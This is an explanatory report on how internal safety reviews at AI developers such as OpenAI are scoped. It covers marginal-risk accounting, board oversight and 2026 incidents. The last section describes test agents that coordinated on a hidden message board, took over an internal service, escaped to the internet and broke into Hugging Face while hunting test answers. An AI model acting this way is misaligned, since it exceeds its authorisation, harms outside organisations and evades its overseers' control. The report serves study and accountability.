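# What internal safety review at AI developers covers, and whether it counts costs beyond the developer's own products

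## Internal review, the reviewed unit and costs that fall outside it

Internal safety review is how a company that builds AI models decides whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. It matters most at the developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The review is done by a group inside the developer or a committee of its board. The reviewers follow the developer's safety framework, a published set of rules that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. Several developers began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.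 *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with a published framework by October 2025.

The frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. Some costs of AI development come instead from the race between companies, changes in the job market, or tests that go wrong. Whether a review body considers those costs depends a good deal on exactly what it reviews.

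### From training to release

Training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. The developer's own staff may then use the model before the company decides whether to release it to outside users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

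OpenAI's protections change as a model moves from research to practical use. During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people intend, so it keeps the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without live internet access. Employees who use a model for practical work can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring.

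A developer can stop at any point on this path, and two did in 2026. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI stopped at a later stage in August, when it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

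Anthropic has a separate gate for internal use and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at the final gate. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

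Developers can also stop an activity without a formal review. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity themselves if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Outsiders see much less of internal use, the middle stage, than of release. Release exposes a model to public scrutiny, and companies often make improvements when problems become visible, but internal use brings no such pressure, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the same subject, describes a significant information gap about how developers use their own systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements of late 2026 have narrowed that gap somewhat, though they are the companies' own accounts.

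### The reviewed unit and external cost

The reviewed unit is the thing a review assesses. In a hospital it may be one patient's treatment, in research ethics one study, and in the nuclear industry one plant. At an AI developer it is usually one model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* observes that many emerging practices in AI risk management focus on the model, through testing and safeguards on its inputs and outputs. But it can be unclear where the model ends, because other companies adapt it and build it into their own products. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no standard way to list such dependencies when a developer sets the boundary of a review.

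An external cost, which economists call a negative externality, falls on people who are neither the reviewed party nor its customers. Smoke from a factory is the usual example. A system-level externality is an external cost that arises from many actors or products together and that nobody can trace to one of them. Smog over a city of a million cars is an example, since no single driver causes it and stopping any one car would leave the air as it was.

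The effects of AI lie at four distances from the product.

Harm to users is the cost closest to the developer's own product. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice and the person who asked for it falls ill, a customer bears the cost, so it is not external in the economist's sense. The developer also has commercial reasons to care about it.

Users who misuse a model can harm third parties. CBS News reported in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used Anthropic's model Claude in a cyber attack on foreign governments (*Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*).

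Testing a model can harm outsiders even when no customer is involved. Google reported in September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies the previous May during a test of its cybersecurity capabilities. It got into one company by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details from a public repository, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

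Aggregate harm arises only from the combined effect of many models, companies or uses. Employment is the clearest example. Amodei told CBS News that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and if that forecast came true, no single model would have caused the losses. Competition between developers is another example. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model with no published sign of safety testing, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that the release strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners too. Cheap machine-written text could also damage public information by making readers doubt everything they read, even if most of the individual texts were harmless. Markets could suffer too, if agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) from different developers reacted to one another in ways that no developer's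 own tests would reveal.

A review of one model can catch much of the user harm and misuse harm, because testers can give the model a dangerous request and check its answer. Testing harm is harder to review because the test that informs the review may itself cause the harm. Aggregate harm has no obvious place in the procedure. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that competitive races and organisational failures affect the likelihood of catastrophe, and that current model-level evaluations largely do not cover the organisational risks.

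### Five questions for any review

Reviews of AI models, drug trials and reactors differ in almost every detail, but the same five questions apply to all of them:

1. What is the unit?
2. What triggers review?
3. Which harms count?
4. Who decides?
5. Who can check?

AI developers usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which the developer must take specified measures. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such thresholds are a proxy for risk and do not measure it. The British nuclear industry, by comparison, uses the probability of a death and treats anything above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Capability thresholds also miss harms that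 no test of the model reveals, such as a weakening job market.

Developers also narrow their reviews by choosing which harms to prioritize. In 2025, OpenAI gave priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A sudden epidemic fits these criteria well, but the gradual loss of junior jobs does not, because it would take years and governments could in principle repair some of the damage. The criteria may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, often without an explicit rule for judging the total.

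A research team, an executive or the board may make the decision, and it matters which, because each bears a different share of the cost of a delay. Checking requires access. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues described outside firms that test particular capabilities, but found little evidence that anyone assured a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own framework. WPXI reported that by late 2026 Anthropic had let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A review of one model would not have measured this pace, because it is a property of the company.

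### An invented example of marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds, given what other developers have released or are expected to release. The example below uses invented numbers to show what happens when several reviewers assess marginal risk at once.

Five developers can each release a model with the same dangerous capability. The first release creates a 1.0% yearly chance of disaster. Each further release adds 0.1 percentage points, because someone who wants to cause harm gains little from a second model with the same capability. The five releases together create a yearly chance of 1.0 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4%.

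Now each developer's reviewer takes the other four releases as given. The risk is 1.3% without that developer's model and 1.4% with it, so each reviewer finds an added risk of 0.1 percentage points. The five findings sum to 0.5 points, so 0.9 points of the 1.4% risk are not attributed to any developer.

| Developers releasing | Total yearly risk (%) | Each reviewer's finding (points) | Sum of findings (points) | Attributed to nobody (points) |
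|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The gap exists with as few as two developers, since each can hold the other responsible. If every developer allowed itself up to 0.2 points, all five models would pass, whereas a limit of 0.5% on the total would have ruled out even the first.

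The findings depend heavily on the baseline, the situation with which the reviewer compares the release. If the models come out one after another and each reviewer includes in the baseline only those already on the market, the findings are 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to the full total. The 0.9 points are left out only if the first developer also treats its rivals' future releases as settled. If the baseline is instead a world with none of these models, every reviewer recognizes the danger and finds 1.0, but the findings sum to 5.0, far more than the true total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this last kind of baseline, first estimating the risk without language models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

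A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* worked through a grimmer hypothetical with the same structure. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of making it safe enough. The overall chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points. If each developer counted only the risk it adds, the three figures would sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total.

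### For and against marginal reasoning

The defence is correct on its own terms. In the invented example, one developer's abstention would lower the risk to the world only from 1.4% to 1.3%, and the developer would give up a product and its revenue. Williams and colleagues criticise comparison with competitors but still call marginal risk in general a sensible approach, because it shows how much risk a model adds and is easier to estimate than the absolute probability of an event that has never happened. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Some developers also believe that their own presence improves the odds of a good outcome. If they are right, abstaining might do harm.

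But 0.1 points is only the reduction if one company alone holds back. If all five held back, the reduction would be 1.4 points, and none of the reviewers' findings would show this. Partial cooperation also looks poor because of how the example is built: four abstentions remove only 0.4 points, and the other 1.0 goes only when the last developer joins. The argument therefore depends on whether the other developers' conduct is really fixed. Where an agreement or a law could bind all five, taking their releases as given excludes the most useful remedy.

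It is also an assumption that each model adds only a small amount of risk. Williams and colleagues say that, for misuse, this requires an attacker to know about the rival's weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They doubt that these conditions hold reliably. Harm to users grows with the number of people exposed, and a second unsafe chatbot exposes more people. For loss of control, where a model escapes its operators, two models with a 1% risk each could double the danger. Five such models with independent risks would create a total risk of about 4.9%. If each developer counted only the risk its model added to the other four, their findings would sum to about 4.8%. Marginal reasoning leaves out little of the total risk in that case, so it gives a developer little excuse. The accounting gap arises when dangers overlap, and they probably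 overlap most in biological or cyber misuse.

By October 2025, at least six developers' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to rivals' models as a baseline. To use such a baseline properly, a developer must know what a competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work. This can be difficult to establish even for a developer's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold.

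Standards can slip even when a review's findings are accurate. If developers judge their risk against their competitors', the least careful company sets the standard for everyone, and many small increases that are each defensible can add up unnoticed. *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can also shrink the marginal risk of every release by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed.

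Williams and colleagues offer an analogy. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. Each mine can truthfully claim that its own precautions would have changed nothing. Each mine's marginal contribution is therefore zero, and the total is also zero, even though the worker is dying from the exposure. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five mines liable.

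## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board safety committee

At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group studies a model's test results and recommends whether to release it. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees both and can stop a release. Most of the rules are in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025.

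### From test results to a release decision

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. Existing models are covered again if OpenAI significantly changes how they can be used, for example by letting customers train them further. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

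A covered model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker may get past the refusals of the released version. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a High or Critical threshold. If the evidence is weak, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.
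3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
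6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, who are OpenAI leaders, to renewable one-year terms. The framework does not name them. OpenAI wants the short terms to bring in fresh perspectives, but leadership could also decline to reappoint a member who keeps recommending delay.

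OpenAI also asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. The group therefore has to consider how much a delay would disrupt OpenAI.

Some checks exist outside the group. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI publishes its findings for major releases, sometimes with redactions. It also brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them and good ones are available.

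David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before he quit, thinks the procedure is not the main problem. He argued in an October 2026 essay that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He also criticised the company for fixing problems only once they emerge, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account is one former employee's view, but he saw many launches from the inside.

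### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee became an independent part of OpenAI's board in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI gave the committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

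The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission), and the Foundation kept control. After investigating the plans for a year and a half, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

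Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by people from two advocacy groups, reviewed the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. The campaign is not neutral, since it considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public, but it cites the specific provision behind each commitment. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The board safety committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in this area and can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

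The committee can therefore stop a release, and its right to do so no longer rests only on OpenAI's own policy. Its power to stop a training run or internal use is less certain. The agreements give it oversight of both model development and deployment, but they mention a halt only for releases. OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right, explained what it treats as a safety and security matter, or confirmed that the right would continue after a stock market listing.

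OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A committee that judged releases by that standard could consider lost jobs or pressure on rival companies, but only if these count as matters of "safety and security". The public documents do not make clear whether they do.

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for information had held up models on many other occasions, and he recalled no pushback. The public does not know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

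Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do more. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

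The boards of the Foundation and the company also overlap almost completely. When the campaign published its assessment, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October 2026.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September appears to meet that requirement. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards as a director, but the Foundation's own description is more reliable.

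Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself, as a senior technical adviser, from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Because the footnote refers to his government title, the recusal most likely applies only to his government work and leaves him free to take part in the committee's decisions.

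In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave a subjective estimate of the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that doing so would take domestic and international coordination. He added that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. The committee thus has at least one member who thinks about the whole industry, though its formal authority covers only OpenAI.

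In November 2026, California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over their agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on business practices and public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

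### Which harms the framework tracks

OpenAI tests models for dangerous capabilities in three "Tracked Categories". The biological and chemical category covers help with making weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 would. In the cybersecurity category, a model reaches the Critical threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The third category is AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

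A capability can become a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of OpenAI's criteria. The table applies the criteria to large job losses as an illustration. The last column is not OpenAI's assessment.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Large job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm | Probably met |
| Measurable | Tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm | Not met: employers' choices and other models matter too |
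| Severe | Thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Could be met |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could bring about at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Probably not met: the losses would build up over years |

Job losses are left out because they are hard to measure and happen too slowly. A developer can test whether a model is able to do an accountant's work, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs, because that depends on what employers do and on what other developers sell. The losses could still be severe enough to qualify. If five million people lost jobs that paid $50,000 a year, they would lose $250 billion in wages in the first year, which is within OpenAI's range for severe harm if lost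 wages count as economic damage.

The same two criteria would probably exclude a slow decline in the quality of public information. They would also make it hard to track accidents that arise when agents from several developers interact. The framework excludes competitive pressure before these criteria apply, because it covers dangerous capabilities, and the pressure a release puts on rivals is not a capability of the model.

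OpenAI's review covers some external costs. One of the framework's main purposes is to prevent biological attacks, whose victims would mostly not be OpenAI's customers. The framework also covers some effects on whole systems. One stated reason for tracking cyber capabilities is that automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

Self-improvement comes closest to a system-level category. A model is Critical if, for example, it allows OpenAI to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks would then appear faster than its oversight could handle them. This threshold measures the pace of a whole company, which an ordinary test of a model would miss. But it covers only OpenAI's own progress, not whether that progress leads rivals to speed up.

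OpenAI also studies five "Research Categories", which it does not yet treat as ready for the full procedure. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to deliberately underperform on tests. None of the five concerns employment, competition or public information.

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025. It said it removed the category because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a body concerned with showing where digital content comes from. Its Model Spec also describes how its models should behave.

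The second reason bears directly on external costs, because OpenAI saw the problem as systemic and took that as a reason to handle it outside the framework. This reasoning has some merit, since withholding one model will do little to protect an election if voters face persuasive text from a dozen. Rules on political use and labels on machine-made content could address the problem more directly.

The case against the change is that OpenAI could have kept a threshold alongside its other measures. Each release still affects a problem that needs a response from society, and a threshold would have required the Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence before a release. Now even a dramatic rise in a model's persuasive power would not by itself require a Safeguards Report. Of the other measures, a ban on campaigning applies to users, and an investigation usually begins after someone has misused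 the product.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, and acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

The same version of the framework added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

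The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once an attacker can turn to another model. OpenAI says it wants to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", and the conditions offer some protection. A developer that has to announce a reduction in its safeguards will face questions that it might avoid by reducing them without an announcement.

But staying more protective than the rival is a weak condition when the rival is very careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 60%. OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and it is easiest to meet when a rival has already made the danger widely available.

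Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models in deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. It takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other developers that have crossed the same thresholds. To decide whether a harm is new, OpenAI instead compares it with what people could do in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a danger does not drop off the list merely because every developer now sells models that pose it. But OpenAI judges safeguards partly against what rivals offer today, so the required protection can weaken as dangerous models spread.

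In both places, OpenAI treats competition as an external condition to which it adjusts. The framework does not direct the group to consider the reverse effect, in which OpenAI's own release leads a competitor to lower its standards. OpenAI addresses that kind of problem in its policy work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it has called for international standards partly to solve collective action problems.

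### The preparedness team and the framework rewrite

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. The newspaper said that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and had described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing (recounted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

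OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both accounts describe separate people in charge of separate subjects, but they differ on whether those people still form a team.

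The leaders' subjects match the three Tracked Categories exactly, so it is clear who is responsible for each known danger, but no one is obviously responsible for a harm outside the three. The Safety Advisory Group and the head of safety can still look at the risks together, but they would have to notice a risk outside the categories without a specialist assigned to raise it.

On 18 August, a day after the report appeared, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not specify any. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

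On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model, based on its cybersecurity capabilities, and referred readers to the April 2025 framework. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards just as they were needed. OpenAI did describe safeguards for Critical capabilities in the same post, but a standard that a company writes for a model it already wants to release is easier to meet than one it wrote earlier.

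OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework by 9 November 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the documents it wants to require before training runs continue. The posts listed on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include the new Model Spec and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework.

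The effect on scope is therefore unknown, though the measures OpenAI announced in August give some indication. They include stronger monitoring throughout development and earlier safeguards for alignment and security. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). These measures would make review start earlier and cover more of a model's life, but none would extend it to a new kind of harm, such as lost jobs or pressure on competitors.

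### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 is a rare case in which the public knows that a developer stopped a model and roughly why. The company's head of safety systems said only that the model had fallen short of the bar. The News International wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the model because of safety issues it found in testing. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in September, said that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. News organisations have described the decision as a delay, a shelving and a cancellation.

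A model that exceeds its authority can hurt outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face in July. In that sense, the decision also protected people who aren't OpenAI's customers. The framework covers this concern too, because a Safeguards Report can include evidence that a model consistently follows instructions and that those instructions rule out severe harm.

The recorded reasons all concern this one model's behaviour, not the effect of a release on competitors, employment or public information. They also do not show whether the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership or the board's committee determined the outcome, so the case is poor evidence for the strength of any one of them.

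The stop did not apply to the rest of the GPT-6.1 series. OpenAI published safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and its website soon listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models.

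## Internal tests that harmed outside organisations in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release decision could have prevented the intrusion. Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar incidents by the end of September. In these cases, a test of a developer's model harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part.

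### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the most the models could do. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on 26 August 2026.

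| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
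| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's internal systems. They also copied private data, including a 731 MB file from one user's account.

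METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, at OpenAI's request. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain repeats these figures in its assessment.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most agents had already found the string of text that counted as an answer but wrongly believed the grader would require more, so the attack did not raise their scores. Hugging Face still had to treat the incident as an attack, although Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune's report of 29 July 2026.

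### Whether the rules required a review

OpenAI's technical report describes the technical controls around ExploitGym but does not appear to mention a safety review that approved the test beforehand. The rules at the time probably did not require one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, so it did not require them for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, according to a company statement quoted by IT Brief New Zealand. The framework covers only some internal agents, so it is less clear whether it applied to the prototype. Only a few researchers used the prototype, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a rating for it. There is no public sign that anyone asked the Safety Advisory Group whether the framework applied.

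OpenAI published a second set of rules, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain reads it as applying largely to models deployed outside the company. On that reading, it would also leave out most research tests.

Under rules based on capability thresholds, the duty to protect the development process begins only after testing shows that a model has Critical capability, so the most revealing test may take place under the weaker rules. A developer can partly correct for this by assuming that a new model will be at least as capable as the last one. OpenAI had some reason to do so, since the prototype was about the same size as Sol and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent. But OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the prototype, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated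 what the model could do, as Constantin reported.

In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its commercial models. OpenAI already provided this protection to its customers, but not to the organisations that a test agent might reach.

There was a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking requests, because it would also hide how well a model can hack. But OpenAI might have been able to keep a strong instruction to stay within the test and still learn what it wanted to know.

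### What OpenAI knew before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen agents using it in May. A review before the tests resumed might have combined what the two groups knew, but this is speculation, and no such review is publicly known to have taken place.

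Not For Private Gain goes further and infers that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable. There is a strong case that some kind of escape was foreseeable, since agents had taken over an internal service shortly before OpenAI restarted the tests. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as 13 May, but it is uncertain whether staff knew at the time.

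OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so their outside investigation does not cover the advice of 27 June or the response to the outage on 5 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes, though OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

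California's attorney general makes the broadest claim. In his lawsuit, he alleges that the intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI itself had disclosed six further incidents on 16 September, when it also introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

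### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations. Constantin reported that three Claude models had gained access during misconfigured evaluations. In early August, Meta said that a model under development had hacked a third party's system. It attributed the incident to a mistake by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Google disclosed Gemini's May intrusions about four months after they occurred.

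The Medicare portal case in Australia affected a public body. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach.

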